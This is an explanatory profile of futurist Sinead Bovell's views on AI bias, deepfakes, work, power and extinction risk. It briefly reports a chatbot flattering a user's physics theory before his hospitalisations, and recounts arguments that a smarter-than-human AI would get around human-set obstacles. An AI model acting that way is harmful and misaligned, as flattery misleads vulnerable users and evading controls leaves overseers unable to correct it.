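# Sinead Bovell's public views on AI risk, safety and governance

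## Who Sinead Bovell is and how she forms her views

Sinead Bovell is a Canadian futurist. She studies present trends to describe possible futures and how people might prepare for them. She runs WAYE, a technology education company she founded in 2017, and hosts the podcast *I've Got Questions*. Most of her work is explaining artificial intelligence (AI) to people who don't build it, including students, teachers, fashion models, television audiences and, increasingly, company executives. She trained in business and speaks about AI risk as an interpreter and advocate, not as a technical researcher. How far to rely on her views therefore depends a good deal on how she forms them and whom she works for.

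### Consulting, modelling and the Vogue essay

Bovell comes from a city outside Toronto and has an Irish mother and a Guyanese father. As Sinead Bovell tells it on her own website, she took a degree in finance with a minor in chemistry, then an MBA at the University of Toronto. She gave a longer account to her old business school in autumn 2024, in Rotman Insights Hub's *Goodbye smartphones, and other future trends to watch out for*. The MBA taught her statistics, game theory and economics, and it included a course called "strategic foresight", which she credits with planting the idea of her later career. She didn't act on it then. She wanted to be a management consultant and got an internship at the firm A.T. Kearney, where she loved the work but felt some distance from the problems it dealt with. Then a modelling agency scouted her, and the consultancy gave her a year off to explore. (Her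 short biographies have her working there as a management consultant; in the Rotman interview she mentions only the internship.)

While working in fashion, she met people at every level who were curious about AI and the future of work but had no way into the discussions she knew from business school. In 2022 she told the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, that creative people were missing from those conversations because nobody had invited them, not because they had refused. She described her role as that of a "tech translator" and justified it with a political premise, that everybody has a right to prepare for the future and so needs to be in the rooms where people discuss it. Much of what she says about governing AI builds on that premise.

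Bovell's first well-known argument about AI concerned her own job. In July 2020 Vogue published her essay, whose title predicted that AI "will eventually take my job" as a model. Girlboss, a media company for working women, later called the piece viral. In April 2023, Workweek (2023) judged her premonitions "spot on", citing Deep Agency, a Dutch startup that rented out AI-generated models by subscription. That is decent evidence that she saw the product coming, but weaker evidence for the claim in her title, since a startup can sell synthetic models for years without putting many human ones out of work. The word "eventually" also sets no date by which her prediction could be proved wrong. In the Toronto Star's *AI is coming for fashion models’ jobs*, she made a more general point that is easier to defend, that people wrongly assume automation can't reach creative industries.

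### Whom she addresses

WAYE stands for Weekly Advice for the Young Entrepreneur. ITU's *Sinead Bovell*, a short biography, describes it as a company that prepares young people for work and life with advanced technologies, especially minorities and others outside the usual technology audience. WAYE hosts talks and publishes online, mostly for people in their teens, twenties and thirties. Bovell told ITU that followers had changed careers, chosen university subjects or started reading technology news because of what they learnt from WAYE. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

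ITU's *Sinead Bovell* (2023), a biography from August of that year, puts her daily following at over 10,000 millennials and members of Generation Z, while her website now claims tens of thousands. Both figures look promotional, so they give an order of magnitude at best. She has also changed her description of WAYE, which she now says prepares "businesses and the next generation of leaders". She says she has advised more than 17,000 educators, officials and policymakers on redesigning education.

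Bovell comments on technology for CNN, NBC and the Canadian network CTV. She also reaches the wider public through a PBS series on YouTube called *Far Out*, a Substack newsletter, social media and, more recently, a podcast, *I've Got Questions with Sinead Bovell*. The podcast's trailer came out on 23 September 2025, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast I've Got Questions with Sinead Bovell*. Bovell alternates long interviews with short solo episodes. In spring 2026, her interview with the political scientist Ian Bremmer ran 67 minutes, and her interview with Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing bias in AI systems, ran 77. Her solo episode on the job market ran 14. A regular listener may therefore hear much more of the guests' arguments than of hers. When Bremmer argues that the most powerful actors may no longer just be countries, or Buolamwini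 that AI could "kill us slowly", that is the guest's view unless Bovell endorses it herself.

### How she builds a forecast

Bovell gave her clearest account of her method to Bloomberg's series *AI IRL* in August 2023. Speakers Spotlight, one of her speaking agencies, published a condensed version as *Are We Doomed?*. She bases her forecasts on patent filings, job postings, where companies are investing, relations between countries, public sentiment and "a bit of history". She didn't explain why she chose these inputs, but the choice makes sense. A company usually files a patent well before it sells the product, and a job advertisement can reveal demand for a skill before it shows up in official statistics. Sentiment and history are relevant to whether people will accept a technology once it exists. She also told Bloomberg that nobody can really predict when a breakthrough will happen.

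She described much the same process to the Ontario broadcaster TVO that year. Speakers Spotlight's *Are We Prepared for Our AI Future?* (2023) reports that she spoke there of building both forecasts and future scenarios. Unlike forecasting, scenario planning means working out several possible futures, good and bad, to see which actions lead towards or away from each. A Creativity Squared episode with the foresight practitioner Mark Bryan gives the usual steps, which are to collect data, map the uncertainties, then build several plausible futures around them.

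Modelling, Bovell's old trade, can illustrate the difference between prediction and scenario planning (the example is not hers). "AI will replace most catalogue models by 2030" is a prediction. It names one outcome, which will turn out right or wrong in 2030. A scenario planner would start from what nobody knows yet, such as whether shoppers will accept synthetic faces and whether the law will give models control over digital copies of themselves. If shoppers accept synthetic faces and the law gives models no control, agencies generate the faces and models lose work. If shoppers accept them and the law gives models control, a model might license her digital double and earn from jobs she never attends. If shoppers dislike them, human models keep most of the work. A model can ask for a contract clause covering digital copies now, without knowing which future she'll get, because it would help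 her in the first two cases and do her little harm in the third.

This is the thinking behind Bovell's motto, "the best thing we can do about the future is prepare for it". In the 2022 ITU interview, she told young people to prepare for anything rather than one particular thing, and described the ability to change direction as a skill itself.

In practice she also makes plain predictions, some of them very firm. When Rotman asked her about the end of the smartphone, she answered that "this will absolutely happen". She argues that phones have always become smaller, smarter and physically closer to us, and that manufacturers are now investing in wearables, AI assistants and mixed-reality devices (which overlay digital images on the physical world). The investment is evidence of what companies hope to sell. The trend is less consistent than she suggests, because handsets shrank for a couple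 of decades but smartphone screens have mostly grown since the late 2000s.

She also expects independent contracting to be the most common form of work by 2030. She reasons that AI keeps gaining abilities, so the content of every job keeps changing, and a company that expects a role to look entirely different in 18 months will prefer short contracts to hiring someone full-time. The last step is open to doubt, because a company whose roles keep changing might equally want permanent staff who know the business and whom it can retrain, since it has to find and brief a new contractor each time.

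Her forecast to Bloomberg was more hedged. She thought that by 2027 AI would have "quite disrupted" close to a quarter of the workforce, meaning that it would augment people's work and not necessarily automate it. The hedging is sensible, but it makes the forecast nearly impossible to score, even with 2027 about to begin. She didn't specify which country's workforce she meant or how much a job must change to count, so it's unclear whether someone who now drafts emails with a chatbot would qualify. The date is also a little uncertain, since NAB Amplify, reporting the same interview, says the next five years, which would run to 2028.

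These forecasts rely heavily on history. Bovell compared AI in 2023 to the internet in the early days of email, and she often points out that social media managers didn't exist 15 years earlier. The inference is that AI, like earlier technologies, will create jobs nobody can yet name. That probably holds for as long as people can do some of the new work better or more cheaply than AI can. Unlike social media, which couldn't run a company's accounts itself, AI might be able to do many of the jobs it creates. Bovell assumes some work will remain for people, because her future contractors sell "the skills that AI doesn't have", but she gives no argument for how long AI will lack those skills.

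Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, has a more basic objection to this genre. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast episode from The Maybe, she argues that a prediction from a powerful person works as a disguised command. People believe it, buy the product and reorganise their companies around it, which makes it come true. Véliz is talking about technology executives, not Bovell, and she recommends preparation over prediction, which is close to Bovell's motto. But Bovell also told Bloomberg that whatever your job is, "you have to start using these tools". That is sound career advice if the forecast is right, but it is also the kind of statement Véliz worries about, and it benefits the companies that sell the tools.

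### Clients and advisory roles

Some of those companies are Bovell's clients. *Sinead Bovell*, her page at the agency UTA Speakers, names Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Deloitte among the companies she helps to "anticipate disruption", and lists her as host of a Microsoft programme, *On Second Thought*. Google and Microsoft build and sell AI, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and Deloitte advises other firms on adopting it. She therefore has a commercial interest in an industry whose conduct she comments on.

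That doesn't necessarily mean she slants her opinions to suit her interests. In the Rotman interview she blamed the business models of big social media platforms for political polarisation, and said that AI should serve humanity's incentives, "not just those of corporations". Such statements go against her interests, which is some reason to think they are sincere. Her reassurances and her calls for everyone to adopt AI tools serve her interests, so readers should want more independent support for them.

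Bovell's public appointments are less clear than her biographies suggest. On her website, she says she "currently serves as an expert advisor" to the United Nations AI Advisory Body, with a focus on the future of work and AI's long-term trajectory. The UN Secretary-General convened this 39-member body for twelve months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how countries might govern AI together, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* does not list Bovell.

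Bovell was not a member of the body, but she could have advised it without being one. The annexes to its final report of September 2024 list a special session on the future of work, held on 13 May 2024, which would fit her description well, but they don't name the participants. The claim that she advised the body therefore rests on her word and her agency's. *Speaker Bio*, on the conference site of the technology research firm Gartner, repeats the claim in the same wording as her own website, so it adds no confirmation. The word "currently" is also hard to reconcile with a twelve-month mandate that began in 2023, although the terms of reference allowed an extension.

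Her ITU role is better documented. In its 2022 interview, the agency confirmed that she had joined its Generation Connect Visionaries Board in January 2021, and its site carries her statement on joining, about a future in which "no one gets left behind". ITU says the board guides its youth strategy, looks for partners and holds four core meetings a year. The board focuses on young people's part in digital development, so a seat on it is not a credential in AI safety. UTA Speakers gives her a grander title, "strategic advisor" to the ITU on digital inclusion. It is unclear whether she still sits on the board.

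### The record and its vocabulary

Bovell doesn't appear to have published a long policy paper. Her views on AI risk appear in edited interviews, podcast episodes and newsletter essays, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. In the Bloomberg interview, for example, she cites "some studies" for the claim that 80% of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. The condensed version doesn't name them, and a reader can't tell whether she or an editor left the reference out. For the same reason, a missing premise in one of her arguments is weak evidence that she has no answer. The date of a remark also matters, because one from early 2023 concerns far less capable AI systems than one from 2026.

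Several technical terms recur in these interviews and episodes. Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a system's outputs, often learned from unequal historical data. For example, a hiring program that learns from a company's past choices may favour men because the company did. A deepfake is an AI-generated image, sound or video in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not.

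Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend. It is difficult partly because a system can score well in training without achieving the task's purpose. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human wishes. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Loss of control could lead to this, though people might also lose control of a system temporarily and recover.

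## Bias, false media and concentrated power

### The mirror argument

Of these harms, Bovell has explained algorithmic bias most fully, in a February 2024 interview with the lifestyle site Refinery29 for a Black History Month series on AI. The interviewer asked how AI could produce a better future if it learns from a past full of injustice.

Bovell said that AI "holds up a mirror to society". A system finds patterns in records of what people did, including many unfair decisions about who got loans and who went to prison. It will repeat that unfairness unless somebody intervenes. But she does not think the outcome is fixed, and quotes Joy Buolamwini's phrase "Data isn't destiny". People can rebalance a dataset, rewrite an algorithm or decline to act on a prediction. Because people are responsible if a biased system goes into use anyway, she dislikes sentences that begin "AI is...", which leave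 those people out.

Comparing AI to a mirror is slightly misleading, because AI can also exaggerate what it learns. Bovell herself adds that AI amplifies patterns in data. Suppose a bank approved 70% of men and 45% of women with a certain income. A program built to predict the bank's decisions as accurately as possible, given only income and sex, will predict "approve" for every man with that income and "refuse" for every woman, because those are the more likely decisions, so a gap of 25 percentage points in the bank's records becomes a gap of 100 in the program's predictions.

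Whether rebalancing the data would fix this depends on what is wrong with the data. If the bank's files contain few women, the program will judge women less accurately, and adding more of their files will help. If loan officers used to turn away women who could have repaid, more files from the same officers will only teach the program to copy that habit more accurately. The bank would have to change what the program predicts, for example from approval to repayment, but it has no repayment records for the women it refused. Bovell talks of editing history into "one where things would have been more fair". Somebody has to decide what that fairer history looks like, and reasonable people will disagree.

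Her other remedy is to change who works on AI. She says the AI industry has a diversity crisis and rejects the companies' usual explanation, that too few people from some groups have the skills. She blames company culture for keeping qualified people out or getting them fired when they push for change. She also says AI fails certain groups because they aren't among the people who build it.

Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested both remedies in a 2020 field experiment, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*. About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics, and the researchers randomly varied their training data, incentives and guidance. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Women and engineers from minorities did not write less biased code than their colleagues. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors,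 so averaging across groups improved the predictions.

That is good support for fixing data and more qualified support for diverse teams. But the engineers worked separately, so the experiment couldn't capture somebody in a meeting noticing a problem the others had missed, which is what Bovell mostly seems to have in mind. She told Refinery29 that this takes no coding skill, only "knowing when fairness is or isn't being displayed".

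More recent work complicates the mirror comparison. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had large language models screen job candidates. When given realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Models that simply reflected hiring history would show the opposite bias. The developers' later training of the models is one plausible explanation, though others are easy to invent. Instructions not to discriminate didn't reliably remove the gap. It fell below 2.5% when the researchers found and neutralised the patterns of internal activity that encode race and gender. This supports Bovell's view that people can change the outcome, though the fix that worked was neither of the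 two she proposes.

### Levi's, Shudu and neutral tools

Bovell also rejects the common idea that technology is "just a tool". If it were, all the ethical responsibility would fall on the user. But designers' choices reflect their culture, economy and time, and can exclude people before a product has any users.

Her examples come from fashion. Levi's announced in 2023 that it would test AI-generated models to show its clothes on a wider range of people. It said they would supplement human models, though the Refinery29 interviewer described them as replacements. Bovell said the idea might be interesting if the people coding the avatars resembled both the avatars and the customers Levi's wanted to reach. Otherwise, she said, it raised "nothing but alarm bells".

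A white British photographer created Shudu, a computer-generated Black model. Workweek's *Role Model Behavior With Futurist Sinead Bovell* (2023) quotes Bovell asking who gets to profit from an identity when its creator never had the experiences that come with it. Creators give such models life stories and causes to champion, which makes the problem worse. She told Refinery29 she calls this "digital cultural appropriation". She treats misrepresentation as a separate risk from the profit, one that arises when a white man's idea of a Black woman influences what people buy and who feels included.

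Bovell's test for Levi's was whether the coders look like the avatars. A diverse coding team would help with misrepresentation, but it wouldn't replace any bookings Black models lose to avatars. Bovell raised that problem herself in Workweek, where she asked whether the gains models had fought for would go to "a coder somewhere in Silicon Valley". She also pointed out that models generally don't own their images, so they may have little control over a digital copy.

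### The post-reality era

When Bovell spoke to Refinery29, deepfake sexual images of Taylor Swift were circulating, and an AI-generated President Biden was telling people not to vote. She called the situation a nightmare but took some comfort in the fact that governments had barely tried to stop it.

Bovell's later work on false media concerns a "post-reality era", in which AI increasingly shapes or generates the information people consume, the content they enjoy and even their relationships. She released a 20-minute solo podcast episode on the subject on 19 March 2026, but had already made the argument in an essay, *The Post-Reality Era*, apparently from the second half of 2025. The essay starts with Velvet Sundown, a band that became popular on Spotify before listeners learnt that AI had generated its songs, pictures and members. Bovell asked her followers whether such an experience counts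 as real, and most said yes. She concludes that people are beginning to judge reality by how something feels and what it moves them to do, regardless of who or what produced it.

A deepfake does harm when people believe it. Listeners have to think that Biden made the call, so proof that the recording is fake removes much of its power. But someone with an AI companion usually knows that it is software, and the harm comes from how much they trust and rely on it. Bovell's example is a friend who skips your birthday for a date with her AI boyfriend. She cites figures suggesting that this isn't entirely fringe, with nearly one in five US adults saying they have used an AI system designed for companionship or romance.

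Dependence can produce false beliefs too. Bovell retells a Wall Street Journal report about a 30-year-old autistic man who asked ChatGPT to critique his theory of faster-than-light travel. The chatbot kept praising the idea and reassured him when he showed distress. He then had manic episodes and was hospitalized twice. Cases like this can't show how often chatbots cause such episodes, or how many of the people affected would have become ill anyway.

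Bovell's most original point is that false beliefs can now form in private conversations with chatbots. Social media platforms choose what each user sees, but other people can also find, read and dispute those posts. A chatbot can write a story for one person, with its own examples and emotional framing, and nobody else can challenge it until that person acts on it. Bovell thinks millions of these private stories could weaken democracy, because a society needs some shared facts to agree on anything.

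A private chat can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The privacy and personal tailoring that worry Bovell probably helped, because the chatbot could answer each person's own reasons. So whether a chatbot weakens or strengthens false beliefs depends a lot on what its developer trains it to do.

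Bovell partly agrees, since she describes constant flattery as a product decision. She suggests that chatbots pause after a long run of praise, offer credible counterarguments when a user's sense of importance starts to inflate, and show sources before a polished answer. She also imagines users telling an assistant to pass on only explanations endorsed by at least two qualified economists. That might improve the information, but two users could choose different economists and still disagree as much as before.

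She also hopes that people will become less attached to chatbots once they understand them as engines that predict likely words. Her own poll gives some reason to doubt this, since her followers knew that a machine had made Velvet Sundown's music and most said the experience counted anyway. A reader commenting on the essay raised a related objection, that media literacy campaigns haven't kept people out of information bubbles and that the people who most need help may be the least likely to seek it.

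### Small rooms

Bovell blames the state of social media on decisions by "a lot of very powerful people in very small rooms", and wants to keep AI from going the same way. In 2023 she complained to Girlboss that the debate seemed to be "only tuning into big tech". There are two arguments here for a wider debate, that people have a right to a say in decisions that change their lives and that they notice harms builders miss. Builders could in principle learn about those harms through better research, but that wouldn't give anyone else a say.

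She is cautious about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work, for the same reason. "Who's suggesting that? That matters," she told Girlboss. She doesn't see it as a great solution when it comes from the larger technology companies, because it suggests a world in which "we just let tech do everything" and people don't contribute. She was more open to paid retraining, or financial support while people move between jobs.

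Bovell's suspicion of AI companies that promote a basic income is reasonable, since a company that expects to profit from replacing workers has an interest in making the replacement look painless. That is a reason to check the proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal bad, and plenty of people with no stake in AI support a basic income. An unconditional payment also wouldn't stop anyone from contributing, since people could still take jobs, raise children or volunteer. Dependence is a stronger objection. If a few companies own the systems that do most of the work, everyone else's income depends on those companies' continued willingness to pay, or on a government strong enough to tax them. Bovell doesn't make this argument explicitly in the interview, but it fits her concern about power better than the point about contributing does. Her preferred alternative, support between jobs,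 only works if there is another job to move to.

In early 2026, Bovell's newsletter essay *Who's Designing the Next Economy?* returned to the question of who decides. It opens by describing how a memo from Citrini, a financial newsletter, rattled investors and briefly knocked IBM's shares down by a double-digit percentage. The memo imagined a "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in which AI rapidly automates white-collar jobs and the damage spreads through the economy. A newsletter with no public mandate had moved the share prices of some of the world's largest companies within days by publishing a hypothetical story.

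In a live podcast episode on 5 March, she discussed the memo and a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War. Bovell said the government was pressing the company to use its technology in ways that violated the company's ethics. The case complicates her picture of small rooms full of technology executives, because a government was pressuring a company and the public had little direct say over either.

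Her May 2026 episode with Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk firm Eurasia Group, is about the balance of power between countries and companies. Bremmer, not Bovell, argues there that governance urgently needs rethinking for a world where some of the strongest actors aren't states. Bovell's concern with corporate power makes her a sympathetic host. But her own argument is mainly about who gets to take part in decisions, and someone could accept it while thinking governments will remain firmly in charge.

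### Forecasts about work

Bovell told Bloomberg in 2023 that AI would disrupt close to a quarter of the workforce by 2027. In the version of her remarks that Speakers Spotlight published, she said AI would automate some tasks, but that this was different from automating a whole job. She thought companies already announcing the end of certain roles might be acting prematurely.

Usage data fit this reasonably well. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), by Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, analysed millions of conversations with Claude and found people using it for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. It classed 57% of the use as augmentation and 43% as automation. These figures count occupations and conversations with one company's AI, not workers, so they can't confirm her "quarter of the workforce". But they suggest she was right to expect AI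 to spread through parts of many jobs before taking over whole ones.

In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities responded to the Citrini memo by pointing out that software jobs were rising (Fortune, 2026). The rise is evidence against the idea that mass replacement had already begun, but it is a weak test of Bovell's forecast, because a programmer whose work AI has transformed still counts as one employed programmer. Citadel also mocked the memo's confidence, given that economists struggle to predict payrolls even two months ahead. That criticism applies to anyone who puts a date on disruption, including Bovell.

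Her language has become more dramatic since then. In *Sinead Bovell on AI, Work, and What's Coming Next*, a 2025 episode of The AI Download podcast, the message was still moderate. The host summarised it as AI replacing workflows rather than workers. In an April 2026 solo episode called "The Job Market Is Going Away (Here's What's Replacing It)", Bovell argues that the era of "learn, work, retire" is ending and that jobs are coming unbundled.

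A job is a bundle of tasks that one employer buys together. An accountant might prepare accounts, check them and advise clients. If AI prepares the accounts, the employer may no longer need a full-time accountant, but several firms might each buy a few hours of advice. This is compatible with what she said in 2023, since AI still automates tasks and leaves people with the rest. But it is a much less comfortable message, because the accountant may keep working and still lose a steady salary, and the remaining hours may not add up to a living.

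Promotional material for her appearances can make her sound even more extreme. The blurb for Earn Your Leisure's *AI Is Coming For Your Job*, another podcast that interviewed her, mentions predictions that AI could automate white-collar jobs by 2028, without attributing them to her. Her own comparison with electricity suggests slower change. She told Girlboss that only about 3% of American households had electricity in the early 1900s and that it took decades to transform society. AI can spread faster because it reaches people through phones and computers they already own, but companies still have to reorganise around it.

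### The Hollywood dispute

Bovell's most contested comments on work concerned film and television. In 2023, while Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, she went viral for remarks about AI-generated content on a daytime talk show. Refinery29 mentions the episode but doesn't quote her or name her critics, so the disagreement is easier to judge from the strikers' case and her other statements around that time.

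Coyle (2023) reports in *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on* that AI was one of the main reasons for the writers' strike. The headline quotes the complaint that "too many people are using it against us". Coyle opens with Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, suggesting that people could use AI to rewrite the ending of *Game of Thrones*. A disappointed fan might enjoy that, but a screenwriter could reasonably see a company making a new product from writers' work without hiring any of them.

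Bovell was more hopeful about what these tools would do for creative people. In a 2022 interview, written up in the Arts Guild's *How will AI impact the arts?*, she said AI would change how fast artists develop projects. In 2023 she told Girlboss that it could close a skill gap for people who have ideas but can't paint or write a script. When her interviewer suggested that trained artists might resent this, she replied that they could adopt the tools too and would stay far ahead of everyone else. They may stay ahead in quality, but a studio that wants a cheap, passable script might not pay more for a better one.

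By February 2024 her views were closer to the strikers' than her reputation might suggest. She told Refinery29 that a future in which studios scan people's identities and call it the arts would be "very dystopian", and she opposed using people's data without consent. She argued that acting on television and posting online are now forms of labour, and that people who don't see them that way get exploited. The actors' union had won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas a few months earlier. She had pointed out in Workweek that fashion models in the United States had no comparable union.

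The remaining disagreement is about what happens if studios automate anyway. Bovell predicts that it won't go well for them, because art has never thrived that way, and she expects AI to lead to entirely new forms of entertainment, as the camera led to film. New forms may well come, but they won't necessarily employ the people who lost work. Audiences also may not punish the studios as she expects. When she asked her followers about Velvet Sundown, most were willing to accept a band with no human members.

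## How she explains extinction and loss of control to a general audience

In August 2023, Bloomberg asked Bovell for the most realistic good and bad outcomes she saw for AI. She named neither in the condensed version that Speakers Spotlight published. She said AI was at a very early stage and people were "tuning into Hollywood's version of the future" and assuming they were headed there. In her view, some dystopian futures were possible but avoidable. Because so many people were trying to make AI safe, she thought humanity had "a good shot if we can get our act together".

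This still appears to be her most direct statement about catastrophic AI. She concedes more than her cheerful tone suggests, because a good shot is not a guarantee and she attaches a condition to it.

Hollywood was also only one source of people's fears. Three months earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone frightened that August might have got the idea from the people building the systems. The number of people working on alignment, which she gave as a reason for hope, means little without some idea of how hard the problem is and how fast the systems are improving, and she discussed neither.

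She told Bloomberg that she doesn't consider herself an optimist or a pessimist. In February 2024 she repeated this to Refinery29, adding that she is "just a futurist" who follows the data. That is a reasonable description of her method, but it leaves out what she thinks the data show. She doesn't seem to have ever given even a rough probability of extinction.

Bovell's hosts tend to label her views when she doesn't. Girlboss told readers in 2023 that she was "not sounding doomsday alarm bells". In its blurb for *How AI Will Ignite a New Era with Sinead Bovell*, Question Everything promises to explain why AI is "actually good for humanity". These descriptions could easily leave an audience more reassured than her own words justify.

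### Six minutes with Oprah Winfrey

Her largest platform for the subject was *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, an episode of The Oprah Podcast from 24 March 2026. The main guests were Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns to change technology companies' incentives. Bovell had about six of the 75 minutes. Harris and Raskin had already explained how AI might wipe out humanity by the time she joined, and Winfrey didn't ask her about it.

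They defined intelligence as the ability to reach goals despite obstacles. From this they argued that a system much smarter than people would get around the obstacles people set for it, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it might do harm. They compared humanity to an ant colony in the path of a new highway, whose builders have nothing against ants. They also compared people to chimpanzees trying to guess what a cleverer chimp might do, who would worry about bananas but wouldn't think of nuclear weapons.

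Their most concrete example, which stopped short of extinction, was an AI skilled at hacking that shuts down electricity, water, hospitals and transport everywhere at once. They said companies spend 2,000 times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe or controllable, but gave no source. They called for laws and international limits.

Bovell talked mostly about jobs. On The Oprah Podcast, she repeated her forecast that most people will sell their skills project by project, and said the steady career in knowledge work would prove to be "a chapter of human history". She then asked how to keep power in check during the transition and how to share the gains, which she thinks society has hardly begun to work out. On bias, she said companies could improve their data but were choosing not to.

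Harris and Raskin replied that they shared her concerns but saw a different cause. They said companies focus on racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the work people do, because the winner might own much of the economy. In their view, companies won't put fairness first until the incentives change.

Though polite, the disagreement affects which remedy would work. If companies are simply choosing badly, customers and employees can press them to choose better. But if competition drives the choice, a company that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't, and only a rule binding all of them will help. Bovell's account works reasonably well for bias, because a company can usually make a hiring tool fairer and still compete. It works less well for loss of control, where the safer choice may be for a company to delay its most capable system.

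Near the end, Winfrey asked Bovell whether she had hope. Bovell called the risks "formidable" but said only a hopeless society scared her more, because people without hope feel they can't shape their future. She said the good future will fail to arrive only "if we do nothing", and that this is her biggest fear. Her claim about inaction is too strong, since people could work very hard on alignment and still not solve it in time.

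She advised listeners to use their votes, spending and attention, to call their member of Congress, and to ask at work about surveillance and what happens to their data. Much of this advice suits the harms she had been discussing. An employee who asks about surveillance may well change a company's policy, but that won't make a frontier system easier to shut down. She also told the audience that their "lived experience" qualifies them to take part. It qualifies them to say whether a system treats them fairly and how much danger they are willing to accept, but not whether a system would resist correction.

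Judging by the context, Harris seems to have made the remark about people unsubscribing from ChatGPT in protest. It comes straight after Bovell's last answer and is easy to mistake for hers.

After the show, Bovell wrote in her newsletter that she had focused on the job market and the future of work. Center for Humane Technology's *Our AI Town Hall with Oprah Winfrey* (2026) describes the same conversation as a full picture of the "profoundly anti-human future" to which the current path leads. The accounts probably differ partly because Winfrey had two other guests to talk about catastrophe and invited Bovell to discuss something else. Bovell's silence on extinction that day is therefore weak evidence that she dismisses it.

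### Why she avoids doom

Bovell's argument for how she talks about these risks, pieced together from several interviews, is that extreme outcomes aren't settled because they depend on decisions people are making now. People who hear "just doom and gloom" conclude that they can't affect those decisions and "unsubscribe", which leaves the decisions to the few people already making them. So, in her view, anyone explaining AI to the public should talk about preparation and choice.

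Bovell first made the point about unsubscribing in a Refinery29 interview, where she wasn't talking about extinction. Her interviewer had praised her as one of the few Black voices on AI who didn't say the future would be horrible for Black people. The interviewer later mentioned that a few of her colleagues, all Black women, wanted nothing to do with AI because it seemed so scary. That slightly supports Bovell's claim, but those women seem to have feared discrimination rather than extinction. Bovell extended the argument on Winfrey's show, where she spoke about hopelessness after an hour of discussion that had included extinction.

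She offers no data for the claim, and research on fear messages only partly supports it. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled 248 samples, many from tests of health warnings, with more than 27,000 people in total. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than roughly 61% of the comparison group. The paper found no circumstances in which fear backfired, and the effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the threat.

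Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person can do so little about it. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. But none of the 11 got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less. Alarm seems to make people more willing to share information but not to do more work, and Bovell wants people to turn up. The gentler messages didn't get people to do more work either.

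Both sets of experiments showed messages to people who had agreed to look at them, but Bovell is worried about people who stop looking. Surveys support her more than the experiments do. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 40% of people across 48 markets said they sometimes or often avoid the news, and the most common reason was its effect on their mood. This is the best support for her premise, though the figure covers all news and people aren't always good at explaining their own habits.

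A related worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. Experiments with a few headlines can't show what years of coverage do, or whether legislators have time for both problems. But they are fairly good evidence that a speaker can mention extinction without making ordinary readers less concerned about immediate harms such as bias.

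This evidence supports Bovell's habit of telling people what they can do, but it gives her much less reason to leave the frightening part vague.

She sometimes uses alarming titles. CastFox, a podcast directory, lists her episodes "The Job Market Is Going Away" and "You Aren't Ready For What's About To Happen" (the second is an interview about brain tissue grown in a laboratory). None of the episodes it describes from November 2025 to April 2026 is mainly about extinction. Her description of the "post-reality" episode follows her usual pattern. She names a serious danger to democracy, then says people can do a lot to get ahead of it.

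Her complaint about powerful people in small rooms could also discourage the people she wants to involve, because hearing that seven people decide everything could make them feel hopeless as easily as hearing about extinction could. In *Time to write our own rules*, Martha Lane Fox (2026) asked Cambridge students whether a preoccupation with a handful of technology billionaires makes everyone else underestimate their own power.

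### What she thinks is inevitable

The Refinery29 interviewer asked if tools like ChatGPT were coming whether or not people wanted them. Bovell answered that "technological evolution is, of course, inevitable, but how the future shows up isn't". People will keep discovering new techniques, but the products companies build from them, who may use those products and the rules for using them all remain open. Her example was social media, which people treated like a film with an ever scarier ending until enough of them objected and things began to change.

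Bovell's position on whether AI is inevitable falls between two stronger views. One interviewee in the documentary featured on The Oprah Podcast compares AI to a train that will squash anybody who steps in front of it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, rejects inevitability altogether in an interview with Carnegie Council, arguing that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build. The history of cloning offers some support for Bovell's position. After biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, the technique spread, but many countries banned its use to produce children, and there has been no confirmed human clone.

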